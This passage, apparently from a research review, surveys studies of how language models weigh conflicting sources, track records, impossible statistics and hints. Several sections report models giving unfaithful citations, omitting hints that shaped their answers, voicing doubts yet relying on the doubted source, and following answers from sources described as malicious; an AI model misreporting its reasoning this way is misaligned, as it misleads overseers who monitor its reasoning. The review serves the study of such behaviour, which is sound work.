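| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All five models almost always identify which source has the better record, but swapping the sources' records changes nearly none of Qwen3.5-27B's choices and all of GPT-6 Sol's. Occasional mistakes about the records don't explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both before and after the swap, the effect was still only 0.7 points.

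Identification is also less complete than it appears from the table. When both sources had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never recognised that they were equal, while Grok 4.3 always did. Qwen3.5-27B also got both counts exactly right in only 54.5% of cases. A test limited to picking the better of two unequal sources would miss these errors.

Comparisons between models need some caution because the Qwen models ran without step-by-step reasoning and always gave their most probable answer, whereas the commercial models ran with their providers' settings. If swapping the records raised a Qwen model's probability of an answer from 0.10 to 0.40, or about 1.8 in log-odds, its most probable answer would stay the same and the measured effect would be zero. So a small effect on choices could hide a larger effect on probabilities. The settings can't explain all the differences, though, because GPT-5.4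 also ran with its provider's settings and its choices shifted by only 6.3 points.

The benchmark has no correct answer for questions like the one about the binder, because the evidence doesn't settle them. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying more on a feature doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Independence, time and order

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of independence by building up the evidence in steps. First, one messenger passes on one observation. Next, the same messenger repeats it. Then a second messenger passes on the same observation, and in the last step the second messenger passes on a separate observation instead. With Qwen3.5-27B, the repetition changed choices by 2.0 points, the second messenger by 5.7, and the separate observation by 58.7. Track records had almost no effect on this model's choices, but it still distinguished new evidence from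 a copy.

Repetition had little effect on most of the other models too. This seems to contradict the experiments with conflicting tables, in which a second copy from the same user shifted preferences by 30 points. The difference may come from the prompts, because Zhang and colleagues state which original observation each message refers to, so a copy is easy to spot. Repetition did affect Claude Opus 4.7, which chose the repeated claim 17.3 points more often, and GPT-6 Sol, which chose it 23.0 points less often.

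The effect of independence also depends on the rest of the case. Another part of the benchmark varied independence together with the quality of the evidence and the track records of both sources. In that test, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points, compared with 42.3 in the table, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, compared with 27.0. GPT-6 Sol is the more sensitive of the two models in the table but by far the less sensitive in this test. Because the results depend on the cases used, a comparison over time has to use the same cases each time.

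To test whether models use the time of an event, each case includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00. A report about 12:00 can show that someone has moved it since, but a report about 08:00 can't. GPT-6 Sol's choices followed this distinction almost perfectly. Changing the order of the paragraphs doesn't change these times, so it shouldn't matter, and it hardly affected GPT-6 Sol. Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to both event time and paragraph order, and tended to favor whatever came last in the text. Averaging can also obscure an order effect. GPT-5.4's average of −13.8 points combines −1.7 for reports about 08:00 with −26.0 for reports about 12:00.

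### Making a track record count

If a model can identify the better source but doesn't follow it, a different prompt might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models by inserting text just before the final question. One version repeated the relevant facts in prose, including the track records. Another arranged the same facts as a ledger, sorted by source. A third added a rule to the ledger, telling the model to consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. For comparison, one version contained only irrelevant text of similar length. The effect of exchanging the track records, in points, was:

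| Text inserted before the question | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts as a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Repeating the facts gave the models no new evidence, but it made the track records matter more. The ledger format added little to this, and the rule had the largest effect. On questions that a trusted record settled, accuracy stayed at 100% in every version.

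The same text affected other models differently. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of the track records never rose above 0.6 points, but the rule raised the effect of independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added the exact counts to the prompt for the newer Qwen3.8-27B, and the records still didn't affect its choices.

Irrelevant text also reduced the influence of paragraph order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. A developer who adds an unrelated paragraph to the expenses assistant's instructions could therefore unintentionally change how it weighs its sources.

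### An impossible statistic in a workplace chat

A model can read a source's track record in the prompt. Judging whether a statistic is possible is harder, because the model has to check the numbers against each other. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, researchers at Amazon tested whether models make this check when several sources disagree. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave estimates, and then each model gave its own.

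In one chat, a partner at an investment firm, a bank and a customer put a company's customer retention at about 82% on average, and an analyst reports 49%. The Source Preference Index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the others toward the analyst:

$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the others. The formula is the same as for the weight of advice, except that $c$ replaces the participant's first guess. If the model estimates 53%, the index is (53 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.88, so the estimate is 88% of the way from the others' average to the analyst's figure. An index of 0 means the estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

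The researchers varied only how the analyst supported the figure. The shortest version gives no support. Longer versions describe a sensible method, either alone, with valid statistics, or with impossible ones. In the impossible version, the analyst has data on 2,400 accounts and reports a 95% confidence interval (the range that should contain the true value, given the sample size) of 48.97% to 49.03%. With that many accounts, the interval should run from about 47% to 51%, and one as narrow as the analyst's would need millions. Other versions replace the sensible method with jargon that doesn't fit the task.

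When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sensible method with valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average compared with a bare claim. Jargon had almost no effect. The models were therefore sensitive to whether a method suited the task. But impossible statistics had about 74% of the additional effect of valid ones:

$$\frac{SPI_{\text{impossible}} - SPI_{\text{method only}}}{SPI_{\text{valid}} - SPI_{\text{method only}}} \approx 0.74$$

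For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.50 and valid statistics raised it to 0.60, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.57. Other features mattered much less. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average, and presenting the person in charge as senior made no measurable difference.

The models may have been drawn to a precise number without finding its source credible. To check this, the researchers asked which source the models would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst in 76 to 100% of cases when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7 to 36% when the analyst gave a bare claim.

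### The same statistic on its own

The researchers also showed the models the analyst's claim on its own and asked for a statistical review. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated that the interval was about 50 times too narrow. But under this prompt, all six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

Besides customer retention, the experiment covered the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. In the advertising chats, the impossible statistic is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. The test compares 14 regions, which can be split into two equal groups in 3,432 ways, so the p-value can't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003. In the disease chats, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds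 of data that are too noisy for a correlation above about 0.75.

The table compares two models' reviews with their behavior in the chats. The last three columns give the analyst's average share of the total influence on the estimate, across chats in which different numbers of sources agreed with the analyst. An equal share would be 25%.

| Model and topic | Identified the flaw in a review | Share, method only | Share, valid statistics | Share, impossible statistics |
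|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retention | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, advertising | 7% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, disease | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, retention | 97% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, advertising | 0% | 65% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, disease | 75% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

The 74% average hides large differences between topics. In the advertising chats, the models could rarely identify the flaw even in a review, so they usually had no knowledge of it to use. The disease chats provide the best evidence for a gap between detection and influence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always identified the flaw in a review, but in the chats the impossible correlation gave the analyst slightly more influence than the valid one. In the retention chats, the false precision of the impossible interval didn't sway Claude Sonnet 4.5,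 as the analyst had no more influence than with the method alone. However, an impossible result could reasonably have made the model trust the analyst less than it did with the method alone.

The review also differed from the chat in leaving out the other sources and explicitly asking for errors. The gap could therefore come from the disagreement among sources in the chat or from the lack of a request there to check the numbers.

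### Inside the model

To test whether the disagreement keeps the models from detecting the flaw, the researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average hidden state for valid statistics and the average for impossible ones. They trained each probe on one topic and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing particular figures.

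In the chats, probes that distinguish sensible methods from jargon worked well on new topics, with an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes that distinguish valid from impossible statistics reached only 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. When the claim appeared alone, these probes reached 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the presence of other sources suppresses the signal that a statistic is invalid.

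Two details weaken this conclusion. First, the high values for claims shown alone include an adjustment that counts a probe as successful even if it is consistently wrong. Before this adjustment, probes trained on disease statistics and tested on retention statistics had an AUC of 0.00, meaning they ranked every pair backwards. There was a readable difference within each topic, but the topics did not share a direction for "impossible". Second, a probe trained and tested on retention chats reached an AUC of 0.995 in OLMo. The information was therefore still present when other sources disagreed, although this probe may have recognized the unusual digits instead of the statistical error.

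To find out what the estimate depends on, the researchers also applied causal tracing. They added random noise to the words with which the analyst supports the figure, which changes the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations in one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate came back:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{E}_{\text{restored}} - \hat{E}_{\text{noisy}}}{\hat{E}_{\text{original}} - \hat{E}_{\text{noisy}}}$$

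$\hat{E}$ is the average first digit that the model would give. If it is 5 in the original run, 8 with noise and 6.5 after restoring a layer, then $\rho$ is 0.5. In Qwen, which has 64 layers, restoring the analyst's words had a large effect in the early layers. From around layers 46 to 52, the position where the model writes its estimate mattered more. The results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics.

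This shows that the model's estimate depends on the wording of the analyst's support, and that both kinds of statistics act through the same layers. It doesn't show that they act equally strongly, because each curve is scaled to its own total effect. The researchers therefore measured how much each attention head and MLP pushed the estimate toward the analyst. Together, these components increased the analyst's influence when the method was sensible and reduced it when the method was jargon, but they did not reduce it when the statistics were impossible. This analysis covers only direct effects on the output, so it could miss a correction that passes through other components.

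When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the words supporting the analyst's figure had almost no effect on the model's estimate. The researchers interpret this as agreement removing the method's influence. But part of the drop is unavoidable, because sources that agree give similar numbers, so the model's estimate will be close to the analyst's whatever the analyst writes to support it.

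The tracing experiments bypassed the model's reasoning, but reasoning didn't solve the problem. Four models that could run with or without it gave valid and impossible statistics nearly the same influence in both modes. Further training made little difference either. Across four stages of OLMo's training, the gap in the index between sensible methods and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The last two stages rewarded the model for answers a program could verify. This may teach a model to calculate with the numbers in a problem without teaching it to check them.

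### Why warnings lowered trust in valid statistics too

The researchers tried three instructions in chats where the analyst stood alone. A general request to evaluate all sources critically hardly changed the estimates. A second instruction told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. A third gave them a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment. The table shows how the last two changed the index:

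| Model | Check, impossible | Check, valid | Checklist, impossible | Checklist, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | −0.19 | −0.16 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.24 |

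A useful warning would lower trust in impossible statistics without changing trust in valid ones. *Trust, but Don't Verify* concludes that the instructions produced "blanket skepticism". This describes OLMo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well when they were told to check, since their trust in valid statistics fell about as much as their trust in impossible ones. It's too harsh on GPT-5.4 with the checklist and on Claude Opus 4.5, whose trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

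One likely reason for the general skepticism is that suspicion takes less work than checking. To reject only the impossible interval, the model has to calculate how wide the interval should be, but it can respond to a warning just by trusting all statistics less. That would fit the reviews, in which the models found fault with every valid claim. In signal detection terms, such a warning changes how readily the model accepts claims, but not how well it tells good claims from bad ones. The instruction tested by Basta and colleagues had a similar effect.

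The rule about track records in Zhang and colleagues' experiments worked better, perhaps because the prompt already contained the necessary facts. If a model reads that one source was right in seven of eight cases and another in four, it only has to use those numbers. For the same reason, a note beside the policy document marking it as the current version would probably help the expenses assistant more than a general warning about unreliable sources.

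### Trust scores and citations

It would be convenient to ask a model how much it trusts each source and use its answers to monitor reliance. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, compared such scores with the model's behavior. ChatGPT-4, now several generations old, combined two predictions into one, then rated its trust in each. Labels identified the predictors as human or as machine learning models, or left their identity unknown. The weight of predictor $i$ compared with predictor $j$ is

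$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{|p_j - f|}{|p_i - f| + |p_j - f|}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two predictions and $f$ is the final one. If a person predicts 60, an algorithm predicts 80 and the final prediction is 75, the person's weight is 5/(15 + 5) = 0.25.

When both predictors made large errors, the label "human" lowered the weight by 1.5 points on a scale of 100, compared with an unidentified predictor. The trust score fell by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model's reported trust differs strikingly from its behavior. But the two changes differ by half a point, and each has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points, so this comparison doesn't establish a difference.

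The mismatch is clearer in the results for small errors. The machine-learning label lowered the trust score by 1.4 points but left the weight almost unchanged, while the "human" label lowered both. Large errors in the previous round also lowered both. So the scores contain some information about reliance, but they're a poor way to detect changes of one or two points. In the experiments with conflicting tables, the source with the higher rating was sometimes not the one the models chose.

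A citation is a more specific kind of self-report. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia content. For such questions, a citation is therefore useful evidence that the model relied on the document, but not proof in any individual case.

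Khan and Bhuyan also compared a model with three search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents added unfaithful citations at about the same rate as the original model, and one did slightly worse. This makes sense because an assistant that gives the correct deadline gets the same reward whether it cites the document it used or another one with the same date.

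### Doubts and hints in the reasoning

*Trust, but Don't Verify* shows that a model can express doubts about a source in the reasoning it writes before answering and still rely on that source, so searching this text for doubts can mislead a monitor. In one chat about retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" about the analyst's interval. It then decided to give the analyst significant weight and estimated 52 to 55%, which is an index between 0.82 and 0.91. In a chat about disease, Claude Opus 4.5 first noted that the correlation of 0.97 could be a sign of a flawed analysis, but later cited it as a reason to trust the source.

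A language model classified the reasoning from five models. In the retention chats, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval 15.4% of the time but endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned it 29.4% of the time and endorsed the analyst in 48% of those cases. In the disease chats, both models questioned the statistic less than 3% of the time, although they had identified the flaw in at least 96% of reviews. A monitor that treated every expressed doubt as a loss of trust would often be wrong, and it would seldom find doubts in the disease chats.

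The percentages are rough because it's often unclear whether a passage counts as questioning a source. In a check of 100 examples, a researcher found 24 that questioned the source and the classifier found 21, but only 13 examples were in both groups.

Other studies plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly better than other models at describing the cues that influenced them, even after accounting for false positives (mentions of cues that had no influence). The paper suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may have encouraged this, but it lacked enough information about the models' training to test the idea. Khan and Bhuyan's results suggest that any such benefit doesn't automatically extend to citations.

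In *Lie to Me* (2026), the measured disclosure rate depended heavily on the classification method. A Claude Sonnet judge classified 69.7% of the texts as disclosing the hint, while a combination of keyword rules and another language model classified 82.6% that way. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 points. Changing a monitor's classifier could therefore produce a large change in measured disclosure even if the monitored model's behavior stayed the same.

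In *Lie to Me*, models from every family were also less likely to disclose hints involving social pressure than hints involving broken rules. The employee's belief that the deadline is 30 April is a mild form of social pressure, so the expenses assistant might follow it without mentioning it. Some models mentioned a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so someone who reads only the answers may miss part of what the model disclosed. The size of this gap is uncertain because the study measured it by matching keywords.

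The Amazon researchers had to leave GPT-5.4 out of that analysis because the service they used to access it didn't return its reasoning. Exchanging two sources' track records requires only the model's answers, so it also works when the reasoning is unavailable.

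## How much weight a source deserves

Swapping two sources' track records changed some models' choices far more than others', but this doesn't show how much the records should have counted. For a source with a known error rate, Bayes' rule gives an exact weight to compare with the measured weight a model gives the source. Researchers disagree about when this is the right standard for a language model.

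### A source with a known error rate

Suppose the deadline for expenses is one of four dates and the assistant has no reason to prefer any of them, so each has a probability of 0.25. A colleague says that the deadline is 31 March. On such questions she is right with probability $r$, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to name any of the three wrong dates. If the deadline really is 31 March, she names it with probability $r$. If it is another date, she names 31 March with probability $(1-r)/3$. Her report therefore multiplies the odds of 31 March by the ratio of these two probabilities, and the log-odds should shift by

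$$\Delta(r) = \log \frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

For $r = 0.9$ the ratio is 2.7/0.1 = 27, and the shift is $\log 27$, or about 3.30. The odds of 31 March were 1 to 3 before the report, and multiplying them by 27 gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. The same shift would raise an initial probability of 0.50 to 0.96, and one of 0.01 to only 0.21. The colleague deserves the same weight in all three cases, even though the resulting probabilities differ.

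A colleague who picks one of the four dates at random is right 25% of the time, so the ratio is 0.75/0.75 = 1 and she deserves no shift. A colleague who is right only 5% of the time deserves a shift of −1.85, which lowers the probability of 31 March from 0.25 to 0.05. Her reports are still useful, because a date she names is probably wrong.

With $k$ options, $k - 1$ replaces the 3 in the formula. The formula also assumes that the source spreads its mistakes evenly, which real sources often don't. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a more general version:

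$$\Delta = \log \frac{r}{1-r} - \log \nu$$

Here $\nu$ is the share of the source's mistakes that fall on the option it named. If there are four options and the mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, $\nu$ is 1/3. But when the old web page is wrong, it usually shows last year's date. If the page is right 90% of the time and 80% of its mistakes are last year's date, it deserves a shift of only 2.42 when it shows that date. So one trust score per source isn't enough, because a source can deserve different weights for different answers.

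### Sources that copy each other

If two colleagues reach their answers independently, their shifts add up. Two people who are each right 90% of the time and both name 31 March deserve a total shift of 6.59, which raises the probability of that date from 0.25 to 0.996. If the second colleague only repeats what the first told her, her answer deserves no further shift, and the probability stays at 0.90.

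Often nobody knows whether one source copied another. Let $c$ be the probability that the second colleague copied the first. Otherwise she worked independently and is right with probability $r$. If she agrees with the first colleague, her report deserves an additional shift of

$$\log \frac{c + (1-c)\,r}{c + (1-c)(1-r)/3}$$

For $r = 0.9$ this is 3.30 if copying is impossible, 1.95 if $c = 0.1$, 0.61 if $c = 0.5$ and 0 if she certainly copied. Even a one in ten chance of copying reduces the weight of her report by about 40%, because two independent people rarely make the same mistake. If both are wrong in the same way, copying is a likely explanation. If she names a different date, she can't have copied, and her report deserves its full weight.

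A model's parametric knowledge can also come from the very source it is weighing. If the model learned a date in training from the same web page it now retrieves, the page is not additional evidence for that date. Kawada and Kellis recorded each model's most common wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then suggested either that answer or a comparable wrong one. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own common mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong answers 6.4% of the time. Part of this difference is justified, since an answer that already seems probable needs less support. But if the source and the model make the same mistake for the same reason, their agreement should count for less.

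Kawada and Kellis also gave nine models two different messages that proposed the same answer. The second message added less than it would have alone, and the shortfall was roughly 39 to 71% of the first message's shift. The second message's added effect was therefore too small if the messages were independent, and generally too large if one was a copy of the other. The models largely discounted exact repeats of an earlier message, although repetition had a large effect in the experiments with conflicting tables.

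### The evidence behind a track record

In practice, an observer has to estimate $r$ from a track record. If they start without any expectation and see $k$ correct reports out of $n$, they should expect the next one to be correct with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A source with 7 correct reports out of 8 and a source with 79 out of 98 both get an estimate of 0.80, so their next reports deserve equal weight. But a single mistake would then lower the first estimate to 0.73 and the second only to 0.79.

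In their coin-toss experiments, Li and colleagues measured this difference by adding $m$ new tosses and fitting

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the old evidence, $\kappa$ is the proportion in the new tosses, and $w$ is the number of tosses the old evidence is worth. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, $a$ is 0.78 and $S$ is 0.195, so $w = 16 \times 0.78/0.195 = 64$.

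The researchers compared full records of 64 tosses with summaries of the totals. They selected pairs for which a model's two estimates differed by at most 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of six models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. The weight of a summary also depended on the wording of the question. For Qwen3-32B, a summary of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 128 tosses when the question asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and as much as 42 when it asked about the next toss.

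The discrepancy nearly disappeared in three Qwen models when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether presented as a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the record. A developer who shortens a source's track record to "usually right" removes the counts needed for this calculation.

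### Testing the direction of a change

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an early comparison of language models with Bayesian principles, looked only at whether confidence moved in the right direction. It asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now several generations old, to answer questions and state their confidence with and without a passage of evidence. Under Bayesian principles, supporting evidence should raise the probability of a hypothesis, and stronger evidence should raise it more. Contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

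On science questions, correct evidence raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 0.925 to 0.986, as expected. But a passage from a different science question lowered it to 0.861, although it should have made no difference. Passages from a different field were less distracting. Evidence attributed to a reputable source generally raised stated confidence more than evidence from an anonymous post, but accuracy was higher with the anonymous post.

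The results for contrary evidence are harder to interpret, because Kim and colleagues measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. On school mathematics problems, false reasoning in the passage raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues count such results as violations of Bayesian principles, but a model that treated the passage as reliable and adopted its wrong answer would produce the same pattern. A clearer test would track the probability of one particular answer.

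### What a dog's opinion is worth

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with three small reasoning models. They selected 800 multiple-choice questions for each model and chose one option per question without looking at the answer key. The model then answered each question 200 or 500 times without a hint, and the same number of times with a hint saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the chosen option was right.

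A hint shifted the log-odds of the named option by about the same amount on average for any starting probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the ratios among the other options hardly changed. Bayes' rule predicts this form, but it can't justify the size of the shifts. The dog's opinion added 2.40 on average in Qwen 3.5-2B and 2.08 in Gemma 4-E2B. Solving the formula for $r$ shows that a source would have to be right 79% and 73% of the time, respectively, to deserve these shifts. Qwen wrote in its reasoning in one case, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor's opinion added 3.86 and 3.42, which correspond to accuracies of 94% and 91%. A friend's opinion counted about as much as a dog's.

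To compare the models directly with the standard, Guo and colleagues replaced the dog with an independent predictor. The prompt gave the predictor's accuracy and explained that it otherwise chose evenly among the three wrong options. The table shows the average shifts on 200 questions per model:

| Stated accuracy | Deserved shift | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.003 | 1.723 |
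| 5% | −1.846 | 2.526 | 1.515 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.696 | 1.592 |
| 50% | 1.099 | 2.888 | 1.613 |
| 75% | 2.197 | 3.300 | 1.680 |
| 95% | 4.043 | 3.989 | 1.913 |

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved strongly toward the answer of a predictor no better than chance, and even toward the answer of one that was never right. Gemma also relied too little on accurate predictors. Qwen's shift at 95% was almost exactly right, so testing it with only one highly accurate source would have revealed no problem.

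When the professor thought that an option was wrong, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. An option picked by a predictor that is never right must also be wrong, but neither model's answers reflected this.

The models also followed sources the prompt described as hostile. An answer from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still gained 0.44 on average in both models, as if the actor were right 34% of the time. The effect varied widely between questions. The model sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction and sometimes rejected it because of the stated intent. Guo and colleagues also placed the professor's and the dog's opinions in a passage supposedly retrieved from a website, with a warning not to rely on it. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but about 1.0 or more remained.

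The models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Results vary even among Gemma models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, sources misled one Gemma model far more often when they were described as more reliable.

### Rewarding a model for following hints

Training that rewards a model for agreeing with people could explain these shifts. Guo and colleagues tested this on a very small transformer, using 800 artificial questions with four possible answers each. The model first learned how much to rely on two sources. One was right 47.5% of the time and deserved a shift of 1, and the other was right 25% of the time and deserved none. They then rewarded the model for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint, and penalized it for moving away from its earlier response to the same hint.

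With a reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best strategy adds $R/\beta$ to the log-odds of the hinted answer. Guo and colleagues used $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, so training should add 1.67. If nothing else changed, the model would rely on the useless source as if it were right 64% of the time and on the better one as if it were right 83%.

Something else did change, because the model's answers without hints also moved, although this stage of training included no questions without hints. The final shift is therefore

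$$\Delta = A + B - C$$

where $A$ is the response to the hint before this training, $B$ is the change in the answer with the hint, and $C$ is the change in the answer without it. A source's measured shift can thus change between two versions of a model even if the answers with the source stay the same.

After training, the useless source had a clearly positive effect, though a smaller one than the better source. The resemblance to the results for the dog and the professor is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the point in training at which the curves looked most like those of the language models. They say the experiment doesn't establish why Qwen and Gemma follow hints.

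### Doubting the stated reliability

The deserved shifts in the table assume that the model accepts the stated accuracy. The model could reasonably reject it, because anyone can write that a predictor is right 95% of the time. Kawada and Kellis point out that a model can't verify where a message came from by reading it if someone else could have written the same text. In their experiments, all nine arithmetic models accepted a wrong value more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user presented it as their own belief, even though a user can type either claim. Kawada and Kellis suggest that software should authenticate a tool's output outside the text, using a key that nobody else has.

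The standard can take such doubt into account. Suppose a model believes the stated accuracy $r$ with probability $t$, and otherwise assumes an accuracy of $r_0$. It should then treat the source as if its accuracy were

$$r_{\text{eff}} = t\,r + (1-t)\,r_0$$

For example, if $t = 0.5$ and $r_0 = 0.7$, a predictor with a stated accuracy of 5% has an effective accuracy of 37.5% and deserves a positive shift of 0.59. One with a stated accuracy of 95% has an effective accuracy of 82.5% and deserves a shift of 2.65 instead of 4.04. So doubt can justify both a positive shift for a source that the prompt describes as poor and a small difference between poor and good sources.

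Solving these equations for the measured shifts at 5% and 95% shows how much the models would have to doubt the description. For Qwen, $t$ is about 0.16 and $r_0$ about 0.95, and for Gemma they are 0.10 and 0.66. These values also predict the shifts at 25% well (2.74 for Qwen and 1.60 for Gemma), so the objection fits the data. But Qwen would have to disbelieve the description 84% of the time and then assume, with no support in the prompt for such a high figure, that an unknown predictor is right on 95% of exam questions.

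Qwen also discounted the wrong claims about accuracy. A source may exaggerate its accuracy to be believed, but it has little reason to claim to be worse than chance. A model should therefore discount a stated accuracy of 95% more than one of 5%. Qwen's shift was about right at 95% and much too large at 5%.

Another sign of reasonable doubt is that it responds to evidence. Li and colleagues gave models a source's report of a coin's probability of heads and told them that the source had been accurate in either 95% or 55% of earlier tasks. The models then saw new tosses. A doubtful observer would discount the report from the start and abandon it once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both. After sixteen tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept to the reported value when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, but revised it when asked about the next toss.

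### When no reliability is given

Usually the prompt doesn't say how reliable a source is, so the model has to supply its own estimate. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, studied this with two urns. One contains mostly red chips and the other contains the same majority of blue chips. The model has to judge which urn the chips come from. It sees one chip, and a reporter announces the color of another, truthfully 80% of the time. The model doesn't know this figure and has to estimate the reporter's reliability $q$. If $p$ is the share of the majority color in each urn, a report of a red chip should shift the log-odds of the red urn by

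$$\ell(q) = \log \frac{(1-p) + q(2p-1)}{p - q(2p-1)}$$

For $p = 0.8$, a red chip that the model sees directly is worth 1.39, and a report with $q = 0.8$ is worth 0.75. A report with $q = 0.5$ is worth nothing, because the reporter is as likely to announce the wrong color as the right one.

Some models often chose exactly 0.5 and hardly ever a value between 0.5 and 0.6, so Arnold and colleagues interpret 0.5 as a refusal to assess the reporter rather than as ordinary distrust. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, refused in 46% of sessions with a reporter described as Black and 9% with one described as white. When it did make an assessment, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable on average (0.85 compared with 0.81), so an audit that left out the refusals would have found a bias in their favor. Counting every refusal as 0.5 reverses the result, with averages of 0.69 for Black reporters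 and 0.78 for white ones.

The pattern isn't universal. Claude Opus 5 never refused, and GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort refused white reporters more often than Black ones. Giving some reporters an estimate of 0.5 and others a much higher one is unjustified when only their race differs. The estimate of 0.5 is defensible on its own, because an observer who considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect 0.5 on average.

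Simple instructions made the problem worse by increasing refusals. With a warning in the prompt that reports aren't always accurate, Luna at low effort refused Black reporters in 72% of sessions, up from 34%, and white reporters in 37%, up from 13%. When told to ignore the description, it refused between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description.

Arnold and colleagues then had the same reporter make one report in each of twelve rounds. After each round, they scored the model's estimate of the reporter's reliability and revealed whether the report had been true. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true value of 0.80. In four of five model configurations, the difference in estimates between Black and white reporters with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. When Luna was scored but not told whether the reports were true, its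 estimate stayed at 0.5 throughout. General advice about caution or fairness didn't improve the estimates either.

### When consulting a source does harm

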